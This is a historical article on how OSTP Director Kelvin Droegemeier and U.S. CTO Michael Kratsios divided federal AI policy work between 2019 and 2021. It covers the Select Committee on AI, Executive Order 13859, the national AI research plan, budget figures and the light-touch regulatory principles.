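# Kelvin Droegemeier, Michael Kratsios and the division of AI policy work in the White House, 2019–2021

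## The two men and their posts

Kelvin Droegemeier and Michael Kratsios were the senior science and technology officials in the White House during the last two years of Donald Trump's first term. Droegemeier, a meteorologist, was Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology and coordinates federal agencies' work on them. Kratsios, who came from investment management, also worked in OSTP, as U.S. Chief Technology Officer (CTO), the White House's lead official for technology policy. Both spoke for the government on artificial intelligence (AI), and it is less clear than their titles suggest which of them led each AI initiative.

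Who led AI policy depends on what counts as leading. Formal authority is the responsibility that a statute, an order or a charter gives to an office. Public leadership is visible responsibility for an initiative, such as chairing it, signing its documents, announcing it or testifying on it. A person can have one without the other. For example, the president formally chairs the council that coordinates federal science policy but hardly ever attends. Neither definition covers private influence. An adviser can change the president's mind without signing anything, and the person who announces a policy may not be the one who argued successfully for it.

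### OSTP, its Director and the CTO

Congress created OSTP in 1976. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019), the Director advises the president on national concerns that involve science and evaluates the federal research effort. He also helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency budgets and regulation, review agencies' proposed research spending. The president nominates the Director and the Senate confirms him.

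The OSTP Director has no direct authority over OMB or the agencies, and the president and OMB's director make the final decisions on research budgets. OSTP's own budget for 2019 was about $5.5 million.

The Director coordinates agencies mainly through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which President Bill Clinton set up by executive order in 1993. Its members are heads of departments and agencies, plus some White House advisers, but they rarely meet as a body. Staff from OSTP and the agencies do the work through committees, including the Select Committee on AI, which coordinates federal AI research.

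Droegemeier's formal authority over the council was weak. Clinton's order assigned management of the council to the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a White House title that several OSTP Directors have held alongside the directorship. Trump did not give Droegemeier that title, and the order does not list the OSTP Director as a member of the council. OSTP told the Congressional Research Service that he managed and chaired the council anyway. John Marburger, George W. Bush's OSTP Director, had also managed it without the title.

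President Barack Obama created the title of CTO in 2009, and Congress later authorised the president to give it to one of OSTP's associate directors. The 1976 act allows up to four associate directors, each subject to Senate confirmation. The Senate voted on Kratsios as an associate director, and Trump designated him CTO.

### Who ran OSTP before Droegemeier

Kratsios joined OSTP early in 2017 as deputy CTO and Deputy Assistant to the President for Technology Policy. The office had no confirmed Director, and Trump did not nominate Droegemeier until August 2018. A Senate committee held a hearing within the month and approved him in September, but the full Senate confirmed him only on 2 January 2019, the last day of that Congress. He took office on 11 January, ending a vacancy of almost two years, the longest in the office's history.

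Lists of OSTP's directors name Ted Wackler as acting director from 20 January 2017, but journalists tended to describe Kratsios as the head of the office. When he announced the Select Committee in May 2018, Nextgov's *White House Announces Select Committee of Federal AI Experts* called him its "current head". Thomas (2020), in *Kratsios Steps In After Griffin Resigns as Pentagon R&D Head*, called him its "de facto head until 2019". Droegemeier told FYI (2019), the science-policy news service of the American Institute of Physics, that Kratsios had "done a phenomenal job of running OSTP" since the administration's early days.

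Wackler has a claim because he held the acting title, and Kratsios has one because he did the work that outsiders could see. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations to the National Transportation Safety Board, Federal Maritime Commission* (2023), the printed record of Kratsios's confirmation hearing, includes his own list of speeches and panel appearances. It has 28 entries between May 2017 and December 2018, including a G7 ministerial meeting and White House summits on AI, quantum information science and 5G. He also put his name to OSTP's business. In August 2017 he and Mick Mulvaney, then OMB's director, issued a memorandum in which they told the Pentagon to favour research with more than one use. Kratsios was deputy CTO at the time, but advice on research budgets is close to the centre of the OSTP Director's statutory job.

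Kratsios reported in his 2019 nomination papers that he had never testified before Congress, so the evidence for his role during the vacancy years consists of announcements, speeches and occasional signatures.

"Running OSTP" may also slightly overstate Kratsios's role. In February 2018 an administration official told E&E News that a "triumvirate" of Kratsios, Wackler and a third official, Rachael Leonard, was running the office. Droegemeier's remark is weak evidence against this, since he was praising a colleague who was about to face the Senate. The fairest account is that Wackler was the formal head, Kratsios was the public one, and all three shared the management.

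Fox Business' *Trump tech adviser defends commitment to tech research*, a report on a June 2018 appearance by Kratsios, put the staff of the Office of Science and Technology Policy at fewer than 60, about half the number under Obama. Kratsios defended the smaller staff by saying that the office had returned closer to its historical size.

### The office Droegemeier took over

In April 2019 Droegemeier told FYI that OSTP had 65 to 70 people in three divisions: science, technology, and national security and international affairs. His headcount was probably too high, since the Congressional Research Service obtained a figure of 58 for 30 April. Only three of the 58 were political appointees. Another 20 were career staff, two were unpaid consultants, and the other 33 were fellows or people on loan from agencies, universities and similar bodies.

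No division had a Senate-confirmed head at that point. Droegemeier planned to keep science and national security under principal assistant directors, who don't need Senate confirmation. He said confirmation was slow and only 18 to 20 months remained in the term. He had also considered adding a fourth division, but said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2019) that he saw no "compelling need" for one.

The White House announced in March 2019 that Trump had chosen Kratsios as chief technology officer and associate director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Trump formally nominated him on 4 April. The Senate held his hearing on 24 July and confirmed him by unanimous consent on 1 August. He was then the only confirmed associate director in the office.

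Droegemeier had therefore inherited both a technology chief and a programme. He told FYI that while preparing for his hearing he found 80 or more projects already under way, including AI and quantum research. "It was daunting to have to learn all that so quickly," he said. He then asked himself what he could add as an academic and a researcher. His account is a reason not to assume that he designed the AI work that came out in his first months. On 11 February 2019, one month into Droegemeier's tenure, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative, the administration's national AI strategy. Vice President Mike Pence held Droegemeier's ceremonial swearing-in the same day.

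### Did Kratsios answer to Droegemeier?

As an associate director of OSTP, Kratsios formally ranked below its Director, Droegemeier. He acknowledged this in written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, where he described the CTO as "supporting the Director of OSTP" in managing the office's resources. When Senator Jon Tester asked what OSTP would do next about climate change, Kratsios replied that the subject was in the Director's portfolio.

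Earlier CTOs had not always reported to the OSTP Director. John Holdren, who was Director under Obama, told a House committee in March 2014 that the CTO did not report to him. The comparison with Kratsios is limited, though, because the CTOs of the later Obama years were not associate directors of OSTP. Kratsios held that additional post, which placed him inside OSTP's hierarchy, as had Obama's first CTO, Aneesh Chopra.

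Kratsios also held a White House title, Deputy Assistant to the President, which ranks below Assistant and above Special Assistant. He had held it since 2017, and MeriTalk reported in July 2020 that he was keeping it. Droegemeier, according to the Congressional Research Service, held only the title of OSTP Director. Kratsios thus had a presidential staff rank that Droegemeier, his superior at OSTP, lacked. This arrangement was odd, and it could matter because such titles can bring better access to the president.

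Some evidence suggests that he used it as a separate position. An official biography, Argonne National Laboratory's *Deputy Assistant to the President for Technology Policy*, described him as advising Trump on technology policy, without mentioning an intermediary. Trump also gave the Director and the CTO separate seats on the American Technology Council, a White House body for modernising federal computer systems.

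None of this amounts to a second reporting line. The Congressional Research Service noted Holdren's testimony about his own CTO but recorded no such arrangement for Kratsios. Kratsios most likely worked under Droegemeier within OSTP and could also advise the president in his own right. Although he was not independent of the Director, much of his AI work began before Droegemeier arrived, so it should not be treated as something Droegemeier had delegated to him.

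### Two backgrounds

Droegemeier had spent his career doing and managing research. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the computer simulation of thunderstorms and joined the University of Oklahoma in 1985. From 2009 to 2018 he was its vice president for research, which gave him direct experience of how federal research rules affect a university. He also served for twelve years on the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder of university research.

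Kratsios had a bachelor's degree in politics from Princeton and had worked mainly for investment firms belonging to the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel, ending as chief of staff at Thiel Capital. Senator Maria Cantwell said that, unlike earlier CTOs, he had no scientific or technical background. He answered that advising and investing in technology companies had taught him how regulation affects them. In his opening statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, he had said that red tape or regulatory uncertainty had too often decided whether a startup was worth backing.

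These histories fit the way the two men divided the work, with Droegemeier handling research policy and Kratsios handling emerging industries and their regulation. Technical knowledge does not explain the division, since Droegemeier was much closer to the technical side of computing than Kratsios, who headed the technology division. Droegemeier had built his scientific career on large computer models and could explain in detail why climate simulations needed more computing power than the available machines could provide. Kratsios was responsible for AI because he had been at the White House since 2017 and because AI policy was largely about companies.

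### The extra posts of 2020

Each man took on a second job in 2020. When France Córdova's term as NSF director ended that March, Droegemeier became acting director while remaining OSTP Director. He served from 31 March to 22 June, when Sethuraman Panchanathan took over.

Kratsios held his second job for longer. Michael Griffin resigned as under secretary of defense for research and engineering in July, and the Pentagon announced on 13 July that Kratsios would act in his place. The appointment took effect on 10 July, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Names Acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering* (2020), so both dates appear in accounts of his career. Thomas described the Pentagon role as part-time and confirmed that Kratsios would stay on at the White House as CTO.

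The announcement also credited Kratsios with "architecting the American AI Initiative". In his opening statement at his confirmation hearing, he had told senators that the White House launched the initiative under his leadership. New employers' press releases and nominees' opening statements tend to give generous credit, so neither source can settle who did what. They do establish that the administration was content for the public to see the initiative as his.

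Córdova and Griffin had both been among the first members of the Select Committee on AI, so the two acting posts dealt with federal AI research from the agencies' side. They also gave each man an agency to direct, which OSTP could not. Droegemeier led the NSF for twelve weeks. Kratsios had a research, development and testing portfolio that Thomas put at more than $100 billion. Kratsios gave a lower figure, a $60 billion research and development budget, in his 2025 questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee, after Trump nominated him to be OSTP Director. He held both the Pentagon post and the CTO's title until the administration ended on 20 January 2021.

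## The Select Committee on AI and the national research strategy

The White House held a summit on AI for American industry on 10 May 2018. More than 100 people attended, including senior officials, academics, heads of industrial laboratories and business leaders. In *White House hosts AI summit*, O'Brien (2018) reported for the Associated Press that Kratsios hosted the summit and that Trump had said little, if anything, about AI.

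Kratsios announced the Select Committee on AI in a speech included in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018). He spoke mostly about jobs, research funding and regulation, and told the audience that often the most significant thing government could do was "get out of the way". He spent only a few sentences on the committee, saying it would bring together the government's most senior research officials to align their agencies' priorities and plan AI spending better.

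Droegemeier could not have had an official part in this, because he took office eight months after the summit. By then the committee had a charter and three co-chairs, and had met twice.

### The charter and the co-chairs

Under the National Science and Technology Council's *Charter of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, the committee advises the council on making federal AI research more effective and productive. It helps agencies plan and coordinate that research and recommends priorities, including some for national security. It encourages partnerships with universities and companies, and looks for ways to open federal data and computers to outside researchers. It also works with the council's other committees and helps interagency documents through clearance. The committee can advise and coordinate, but the charter gives it no budget and no power to overrule an agency.

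Six officials sit on the committee by virtue of their office. Three are the under secretaries for standards and technology at Commerce, for research and engineering at Defense, and for science at Energy. The other three are the directors of the NSF; the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research; and IARPA, DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies. The National Security Council, OMB, the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer and OSTP send representatives, and the co-chairs can add other agencies.

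OSTP, the NSF and DARPA co-chair the committee. The charter specifies that the directors of the NSF and DARPA serve as co-chairs, but for OSTP it names only the office, so OSTP could choose whom to send. If the charter had reserved the seat for the OSTP Director, Droegemeier would have taken it over in January 2019.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018), an account of the committee's second meeting, lists Kratsios as co-chair with France Córdova of the NSF and Steven Walker of DARPA.

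Kratsios still held OSTP's co-chair seat two years later. The National Science and Technology Council's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* (17 November 2020) lists him as co-chair alongside Sethuraman Panchanathan of the NSF and Victoria Coleman of DARPA, who had replaced the earlier co-chairs from their agencies. The two rosters don't rule out an interruption, but Kratsios also signed the committee's research plan in June 2019, so it is unlikely that Droegemeier took the seat and later gave it back.

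The same roster lists Droegemeier as chair of the NSTC, the committee's parent body, although the president formally holds that role. Kratsios therefore co-chaired a committee under the council that Droegemeier ran.

The arrangement may have become odder in the spring of 2020, when Droegemeier was acting director of the NSF as well as OSTP Director. The charter makes the NSF's director a co-chair. On a plain reading, that made Droegemeier the equal on the committee of Kratsios, his subordinate at OSTP, and gave OSTP officials two of the three chairs. This is an inference from the charter. Acting heads usually take over such seats, but they can also send a deputy, and the rosters of November 2018 and November 2020 date from well before and well after his twelve weeks at the agency.

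A similar inference applies to Kratsios. When he became acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering in July 2020, he took over an office with its own seat on the committee. The November roster lists him only as CTO.

### Three tiers

The Select Committee was the top level of a three-level structure and set its direction. Below it, the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI, made up of agencies' AI leaders and administrators, carried out the committee's instructions and maintained the national research plan. At the third level, a working group of programme managers and technical specialists provided expertise and collected figures on agencies' spending.

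Parts of this structure predated Trump's appointees. The subcommittee already existed when Kratsios announced the Select Committee, and the Obama administration had recommended the working group in its 2016 research plan. OSTP and the new committee approved the group on 27 June 2018, according to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which coordinates federal computing research. Henry Kautz of the NSF and Jeff Alstott of IARPA were its first co-chairs.

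At the November 2018 meeting, the Select Committee gave the two lower levels guidance for revising the research plan, and the working group was to draft the revision. A co-chair's signature on a committee document is therefore good evidence that the co-chair took public responsibility for it, but only weak evidence of authorship.

### Executive Order 13859

Trump launched the American AI Initiative with *Executive Order 13859* (2019) and told agencies to coordinate it through the Select Committee. The committee's co-chairs were to decide which agencies had to carry out the order as "implementing agencies".

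Agencies that fund AI research had to treat it as a priority, including in their budgets. All agencies had to review their data and models for material that outside researchers could use, and six of them, including the Energy Department and NASA, were to give AI work more time on their supercomputers. Trump asked OMB for guidance on regulating AI, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a plan on technical standards. Agencies that award education grants had to consider AI a priority in their fellowship and training programmes, with a preference for American citizens. The national security adviser was to organise a plan, possibly classified, for protecting the American lead in AI from rival countries.

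The OSTP Director appears by title in four of these tasks:

- Each year, agencies had to send him and OMB's director their plans for giving AI research priority.
- Once Congress had passed their budgets, agencies had 90 days to tell the same two officials which programmes the priority covered and roughly how much they would spend.
- OMB's director had to coordinate the regulatory guidance with him and with the directors of two White House policy councils.
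- The national security adviser had to coordinate the protection plan with him.

Droegemeier led none of the four. The order does not mention the CTO, so Kratsios's formal authority under it came from the committee. The co-chairs were to choose the implementing agencies and receive agencies' annual plans for AI education. The committee had to make recommendations on AI education within 90 days and report on cloud computing within 180. On paper, Droegemeier was to receive information and have a say in two documents, while Kratsios and two colleagues from other agencies were to coordinate the whole initiative.

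That power was still modest, because the order came with no money and agencies had to comply only as far as the law and their appropriations allowed. The committee also missed the August 2019 deadline for its cloud computing report, and the published version is dated 15 months later. NIST, which also had 180 days, finished its standards plan on time.

### The 2019 research plan

The committee's main product was *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2019), an update of the 2016 plan. Work on it began in August 2018, and in September NITRD's coordination office asked for public comments on the committee's behalf. Researchers, professional societies, civil society groups and others submitted nearly 50 comments, and agencies carried out their own reviews.

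Nobody who responded asked for any of the 2016 plan's seven strategies to go, and the committee kept them all:

1. long-term investment in AI research
2. collaboration between people and AI systems
3. the ethical, legal and social implications of AI
4. safety and security
5. shared datasets and environments for training and testing
6. standards and benchmarks
7. the research workforce

The eighth strategy, on government partnerships with business, universities and allied countries, was new. Many respondents had wanted the government to work more closely with industry, which was by then investing heavily in AI.

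The 2019 plan kept most of the 2016 wording and put its additions in shaded boxes above it. VentureBeat's *What this bald eagle and neural network depiction have to do with* (2021) also judged the two plans largely consistent. Whoever led the 2019 plan therefore deserves credit mainly for renewing a strategy that the previous administration had written.

The safety strategy, for example, treats the lack of methods for ensuring that AI systems are safe and predictable as a critical gap in the technology. It calls for research on making systems explainable, testing them, securing them against attack and "achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", which broadly means keeping advanced systems' behaviour in line with human goals. The passage on long-term safety comes from the 2016 text, and Kratsios's committee chose to keep it.

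The plan deals only with research and does not set research agendas for individual agencies. It excludes recommendations on policy or regulation "by design", and regulation went through OMB.

Kratsios signed the opening letter on 21 June 2019 as Deputy Assistant to the President for Technology Policy, because the Senate had not yet confirmed him for his new post. Droegemeier had been Director for five months. A national research strategy was close to the centre of the Director's job, and Droegemeier knew far more about research than Kratsios did. Kratsios seems to have been responsible for AI in both research and industry, since a simple division between the two would have given this document to Droegemeier.

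Part of the explanation may simply be that a committee's co-chair naturally signs for the committee. But the custom was not fixed. In December 2021 Eric Lander, OSTP Director under President Joe Biden, signed the letter introducing the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021), although that was a report to Congress.

### Lynne Parker and the annual report

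Kratsios and his deputy, Lynne Parker, signed the letter in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), a review of the initiative's first year. Droegemeier did not sign this document either. Malone, reporting for MeriTalk, dated the review to 26 February 2020.

It is a favourable review by the people responsible for the work. The letter alone claims five firsts for Trump or his administration, including the first government-wide count of non-defence AI research spending. The review's account of results needs checking against other sources, but the review is good evidence of whom OSTP wanted to present as the initiative's leaders.

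According to VentureBeat, Parker played an important role at OSTP under Obama, and she later negotiated American membership of the Global Partnership on AI, a group through which democratic countries coordinate policy. By November 2020 she was co-chairing the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI with officials from the Energy Department, the NSF and NIST. She was also on the writing team for the cloud computing report, though Kratsios alone signed its letter to the president. Of the three OSTP officials, she was the closest to the drafting, according to the published record.

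### What the government spent

In a speech at a think tank event in September 2019, Kratsios announced the first agency-by-agency figure for AI research, a request for $973.5 million in non-defence spending for fiscal year 2020, which began that October. Under the executive order, agencies sent their AI spending plans to Droegemeier and OMB's director, but Kratsios presented the total. MeriTalk's report called him the head of OSTP, though Droegemeier had held that post for eight months.

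A budget request is only what the president asks Congress for. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020) gives later figures for the same category, including the amount Congress provided.

| Fiscal year | Type of figure | Non-defence AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Actual spending | $1,114.6 million |
| 2020 | Request | $973.5 million |
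| 2020 | Enacted | $1,118.3 million |
| 2021 | Request | $1,502.5 million |

The administration advertised the 2021 request as a step towards doubling non-defence AI research by 2022. It was 54 per cent above the 2020 request, but only 34 per cent above what Congress had enacted for 2020. The 2020 request was about 13 per cent lower than actual spending in 2019. Agencies had only recently begun counting AI research separately, so some of that gap may come from changes in what they included.

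Enacted funding for AI research for 2020 was almost the same as spending in 2019. The Energy Department's ARPA-E reported $170.2 million of AI research in 2019 and none in 2020, while the combined total for all other agencies rose by about 18 per cent.

The NSF accounted for more than four-fifths of the increase in AI funding proposed for 2021. Its AI funding would have risen from $509.7 million to $831.2 million. But the request for all the computing research that NITRD tracks was about 2 per cent below the enacted level, so the administration wanted AI to take a larger share of a slightly smaller total.

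The AI figures exclude the Defense Department's AI research spending, which NITRD does not publish. The White House's *President Trump's FY 2021 Budget Commits to Double Investments in Key Industries* gives two partial figures for 2021, $459 million for AI research at DARPA and $290 million for the department's Joint AI Center.

### The National AI Initiative Office

Congress wrote much of this work into law in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The AI act provided for a permanent office to coordinate federal AI work, and OSTP opened the National AI Initiative Office in January 2021, days before the administration ended.

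ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office* attributed the office's creation to the OSTP Director, then Droegemeier, using formal authority under the defence act. Kratsios took the public lead, and FedScoop quoted him as calling the office "a central hub for national AI research and policy". Parker managed it day to day as founding director while remaining deputy CTO.

The Select Committee continued after Trump, Kratsios and Droegemeier, who had shaped its place in government, left office. When the White House announced the office, it said the committee would expand, become permanent and oversee the national initiative. *OSTP News* (2021), published by ACM SIGAI, a professional society for AI researchers, added that the committee would also oversee the new office. Biden's administration kept both bodies, and Parker was still directing the office in December 2021.

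## Droegemeier's agenda for American science and the place of AI in it

Droegemeier first set out his views on AI policy before he joined the White House. After his Senate hearing in August 2018, Senator Todd Young of Indiana sent him six written questions, four of them about AI. In *Response to Written Question Submitted by Chairman Thune to Dr. Kelvin Droegemeier*, Droegemeier said he supported a whole-of-government approach to a national AI strategy and wrote that American values must be "central to its development and deployment".

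Much of the rest describes what other people were already doing. Droegemeier listed the three tiers of AI committees, the NSF's research on algorithmic bias and DARPA's programme on systems that can explain their reasoning. He himself promised only to keep OSTP focused on AI, expand its consultation of outside experts and make sure it considered Young's views. Young also asked whether he would support legislation such as the Future of AI Act, which would have set up a federal advisory committee on AI. Droegemeier offered to collaborate but did not endorse the bill.

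Droegemeier's most substantial idea was for OSTP to make trustworthiness and less algorithmic bias priorities for every agency that does AI research or uses AI systems. He wrote that OSTP "can help" in this way, but did not say that he would do it.

### AI as a research portfolio

On 15 February 2019, four days after Trump launched the American AI Initiative, Droegemeier gave his first public speech as Director, to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Thomas (2019), in *Droegemeier Outlines Agenda in First Speech as OSTP Director*, reported that he organised it around three "pillars". The first was long-term planning, starting with a national assessment of American research every four years. The second was partnership between government, industry, universities and nonprofits. He proposed university-based "alpha institutes", funded mainly by industry and nonprofits, which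 could work on problems such as space exploration, climate change and disease. The third was the conditions in which researchers work.

In the speech, Droegemeier used AI as an example of what he called a portfolio, meaning everything the country does in a field, whoever pays for it. Federal budgets list programmes agency by agency, which makes a field's full portfolio hard to see. AI draws on computer science, applied mathematics, industrial engineering, psychology and ethics, so it was difficult, Droegemeier said, to work out how much money went into it or how many students and researchers worked on it.

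He had used the method in Oklahoma, where he was the state's secretary for science and technology. He told Young that planners first list the people, knowledge, facilities and money a field already has, then look for ways to combine resources held by separate departments and organisations. In the federal government, this was supposed to reduce duplication and show where companies were already paying for research, so that agencies could concentrate on early-stage work. Walter (2019), in *New White House Science Advisor Outlines His Goals at AAAS Annual Meeting*, quoted him as saying that the approach did not require "some wholesale change" to the structure of the budget.

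Droegemeier's portfolio idea was not very new. When FYI asked him in April 2019 how it differed from the government's existing cross-agency programmes on nanotechnology and climate change, he called those "really good examples of portfolios" and added that his version would cover companies and nonprofits as well as agencies.

Before Droegemeier gave the speech, Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to report their AI spending. The dates therefore don't support crediting the portfolio idea with the first agency-by-agency count of that spending, which Kratsios announced that September. The count also covered only federal money, so it answered only part of the question Droegemeier had raised.

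### The initiatives he called his own

In the April interview, Droegemeier mentioned AI as one of about 80 projects he had inherited, and nothing he wanted to add was specifically about AI. He still wanted the national assessment, but now thought conducting it every seven years was more realistic than every four. He said he had received a draft framework for the assessment that day, and he wanted to follow it with a forecast of the next 20 or 30 years.

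His other additions concerned what he called the research environment:

- **Paperwork.** A survey had found that academics spent 42 to 44 per cent of their time on federally funded projects on compliance and other non-research tasks. Droegemeier wanted to drop outdated rules but keep those that protect human subjects, laboratory animals and people handling dangerous materials.
- **Harassment.** He wanted a set of principles for laboratories and other workplaces, with training and accountability behind them.
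- **Integrity.** He wanted researchers to meet the highest standards of conduct, which he distinguished from the question of whether others could reproduce their results.
- **Security.** He wanted to stop foreign governments, China's above all, from exploiting American research, without driving away foreign students and colleagues.

*An Interview with OSTP Director Kelvin Droegemeier* (Thomas and Ambrose, 2019), which published highlights of the conversation, mentions AI once, in the list of existing projects.

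On 6 May 2019 Droegemeier launched the Joint Committee on the Research Environment under the NSTC, with a subcommittee for each of the four subjects. He wrote an open letter to researchers about it, visited universities, and by February 2020 had held close to a dozen regional meetings. He told Congress that the committee was among his highest priorities. It is the clearest example of his public leadership at OSTP, and he never took a similar public role on AI.

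### The House hearing of July 2019

Droegemeier spoke about AI when members of Congress asked. On 24 July 2019, the day of Kratsios's Senate confirmation hearing, he testified to a House subcommittee that sets the budgets of OSTP and several science agencies. Robert Aderholt, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked how the administration would carry out its new AI research plan, according to the transcript in the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations for 2020* (2020).

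In his answer, Droegemeier divided the American AI Initiative into research, workforce and regulation, and described the Select Committee's role in it. He said OSTP had recently asked agencies for their AI spending figures, using a definition of AI that Congress had written into a defence act. He put the non-defence total at about $1 billion a year.

Droegemeier called partnerships between government, companies, universities and nonprofits "a really critical part of my personal agenda". He compared American research to a V8 engine running on six cylinders. He said better partnerships were "part of the AI plan", and they were the subject of its one new strategy. Federal News Network's *Updated AI plan calls for more public-private partnerships* had reported that the plan reflected comments he made earlier in the year.

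That link is plausible but weak, since work on the plan began before Droegemeier took office and the public comments on it had asked for the same thing. The idea was popular and probably entered the plan independently of him, although he may have helped it along.

AI was also a small part of the hearing. *Appropriators Query OSTP Head on Pressing Science Policy Concerns* (Behrens, 2019) opens with a summary that mentions climate science and research environments but not AI.

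Later that year, The Hill's profile *Staying ahead of the storm* gave him a larger role, placing him "at the forefront" of federal work on everything from quantum computing to AI to space policy. That broad list describes the work of his office better than his own, and Droegemeier told the same reporter that OSTP had about 90 separate streams of activity. He said his main focus was research environments. He also listed among his top priorities the "Industries of the Future", the administration's label for AI, quantum information science, 5G, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing. On AI, he wanted American principles to lead the world.

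### The research-priorities memos

Every summer the heads of OMB and OSTP send agencies a memo on which kinds of research to favour in their next budget requests. The memo sets no spending levels, but every agency receives it before submitting its request to OMB. OSTP had no Director in July 2018, and Kratsios signed that month's memo with Mick Mulvaney, according to JD Supra. It already listed AI among the emerging technologies in which the White House (2018) wanted America to lead.

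Droegemeier signed the next two memos. Vought and Droegemeier (2019), in *Fiscal Year 2021 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, gave AI research one sentence in a paragraph that also covered quantum science and computing. They asked agencies to favour basic and applied research consistent with Trump's executive order and the eight strategies of the AI research plan. Elsewhere they asked agencies to explore AI for predicting weather and climate.

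Droegemeier's own interests are easier to find in other parts of the memo. Ambrose (2019), in *OSTP Director Details R&D Priorities for Trump's Next Budget Request*, saw his influence in its language on American values and in a section telling agencies to work with his new joint committee. Droegemeier pointed Ambrose to two other additions: research into how far ahead anyone can predict the weather, the climate and the rest of the Earth system, which was close to his own field, and support for risky projects with large potential rewards.

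The following year's memo went much further on AI. Vought and Droegemeier (2020), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, gave it a paragraph of its own, with four kinds of request:

- basic research, including work on ethics, on security, on machine learning that needs less data and on new hardware
- applied research, such as using AI to discover drugs and vaccines, read medical images and search scientific papers
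- shared infrastructure, including national institutes, data and places to test systems
- ways of measuring AI, including how accurate, fair, robust, explainable and transparent a system is

They also repeated Trump's commitment to double non-defence spending on AI and quantum research by 2022.

The last group of requests was the closest Droegemeier came to acting on what he had told Young about trustworthiness. It was less than he had suggested in 2018, because it covered agencies' research but not their own use of AI systems.

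Droegemeier's signature doesn't show that he wrote the AI paragraph, since the OSTP Director signs this memo by tradition and the memo doesn't identify who drafted that paragraph. But the change of signatory suggests how the two men divided the work, because Droegemeier took over the memo from Kratsios while Kratsios kept the Select Committee.

### The president's science advisers

Droegemeier had more freedom with the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts. The council was dormant when Trump nominated him, and he told the Senate that reviving it would be one of his top priorities. It held its first meeting late in 2019, with Droegemeier as chair.

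According to AIP, the institute that publishes FYI, Droegemeier also used that meeting to set PCAST's first task, a report on the Industries of the Future. He later told a House committee that the council had started so late in the term that OSTP gave it subjects to work on, including AI and quantum science. Darío Gil, then director of IBM Research, led the subcommittee responsible. The planned report applied Droegemeier's partnership agenda to AI. In the summary of its February 2020 meeting, PCAST (2020) said the report would cover what companies, universities and others outside the federal government could contribute, particularly in AI and quantum science.

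The council approved its recommendations on 30 June 2020. The meeting agenda (PCAST, 2020) lists Droegemeier as chair and gives Kratsios a ten-minute slot as CTO. Lewis-Burke's *PCAST issues recommendations to grow research and workforce opportunities* reported that members voted unanimously for 21 recommendations. One was to raise spending on non-defence AI research from about $1 billion in 2020 to $10 billion a year by 2030, which would require growth of about 26 per cent a year for a decade. The administration's promise to double spending in two years implied faster growth, about 41 per cent a year.

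Droegemeier promised that the report would not "sit on a shelf" and said that many of its recommendations were already under consideration for the 2022 budget. Six weeks later he and Vought cited it in their memo, but they stayed with the existing promise to double AI funding and did not adopt the tenfold target.

### Oversight or delegation

Droegemeier may have left AI to Kratsios and spent his time on research environments. Kratsios signed the initiative's main documents, and Droegemeier publicly credited him. In February 2020, a month after Kratsios testified in the Senate, Droegemeier defended the 2021 budget before the House science committee. He described the administration's principles for regulating AI and said that Kratsios "has been leading this effort" (House Science Committee, *A Review of the Administration's Federal Research and Development Budget Proposal*, 2021).

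The same hearing shows the limits of that reading. As the only witness, Droegemeier had to defend the doubling of AI research and what it would cost other fields. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's chairwoman, supported the NSF's proposed increases for AI and quantum science but objected that cuts elsewhere would leave the agency 6.5 per cent worse off overall. Droegemeier replied to similar complaints about other agencies that lower priorities might have to "move aside or get less funding". When Randy Weber of Texas asked what the Energy Department should do in AI, Droegemeier talked about its supercomputers, cancer screening and simulations of the coronavirus. He also spoke briefly about safety, repeating a military view that people must be able to turn an AI system off if they see a problem.

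The evidence suggests that Droegemeier oversaw AI as one field among many. He took responsibility for its place in the research budget and left the initiative's coordination and the regulatory work to Kratsios. Much of the evidence for his oversight reflects the duties of his office, since any OSTP Director would probably have signed the memos and defended the budget. His instructions to PCAST are stronger evidence, because he could have asked a new council to work on almost any subject and AI was one of those he chose.

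## Kratsios at CES 2020 and the light-touch regulatory principles

OMB released its draft guidance on regulating AI on 7 January 2020, and Kratsios presented it to the public. He wrote a column about it for Bloomberg that day. Rowe's *Trump Administration AI principles aim at ensuring public trust* summarised the column for readers in health care. On 8 January he discussed the guidance at CES, the consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas. OMB formally requested comments on 13 January, in a notice listed in Justia's *Management and Budget Office January 13, 2020* (2020). Kratsios testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 15 January.

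In the column, Kratsios acknowledged growing worries about data privacy, big technology companies and authoritarian governments, according to an extract from the American Presidency Project (2020). He wrote that these worries led more people to ask whether they had to choose between AI and their "moral compass". In a shorter extract, the White House's *AI That Reflects American Values* (2020), he called this "a false choice" and described the principles as the first of their kind.

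At CES, Kratsios talked more about the harm regulation could do. "If we're too heavy-handed with artificial intelligence, we end up stifling entire industries," he said, as Polit reported for MeriTalk. He reasoned that AI changes quickly, so a rule that fits today's systems may only get in the way a few years later. He also said that any federal framework had to be fair to the people it affected, and that officials should consult the public before writing rules.

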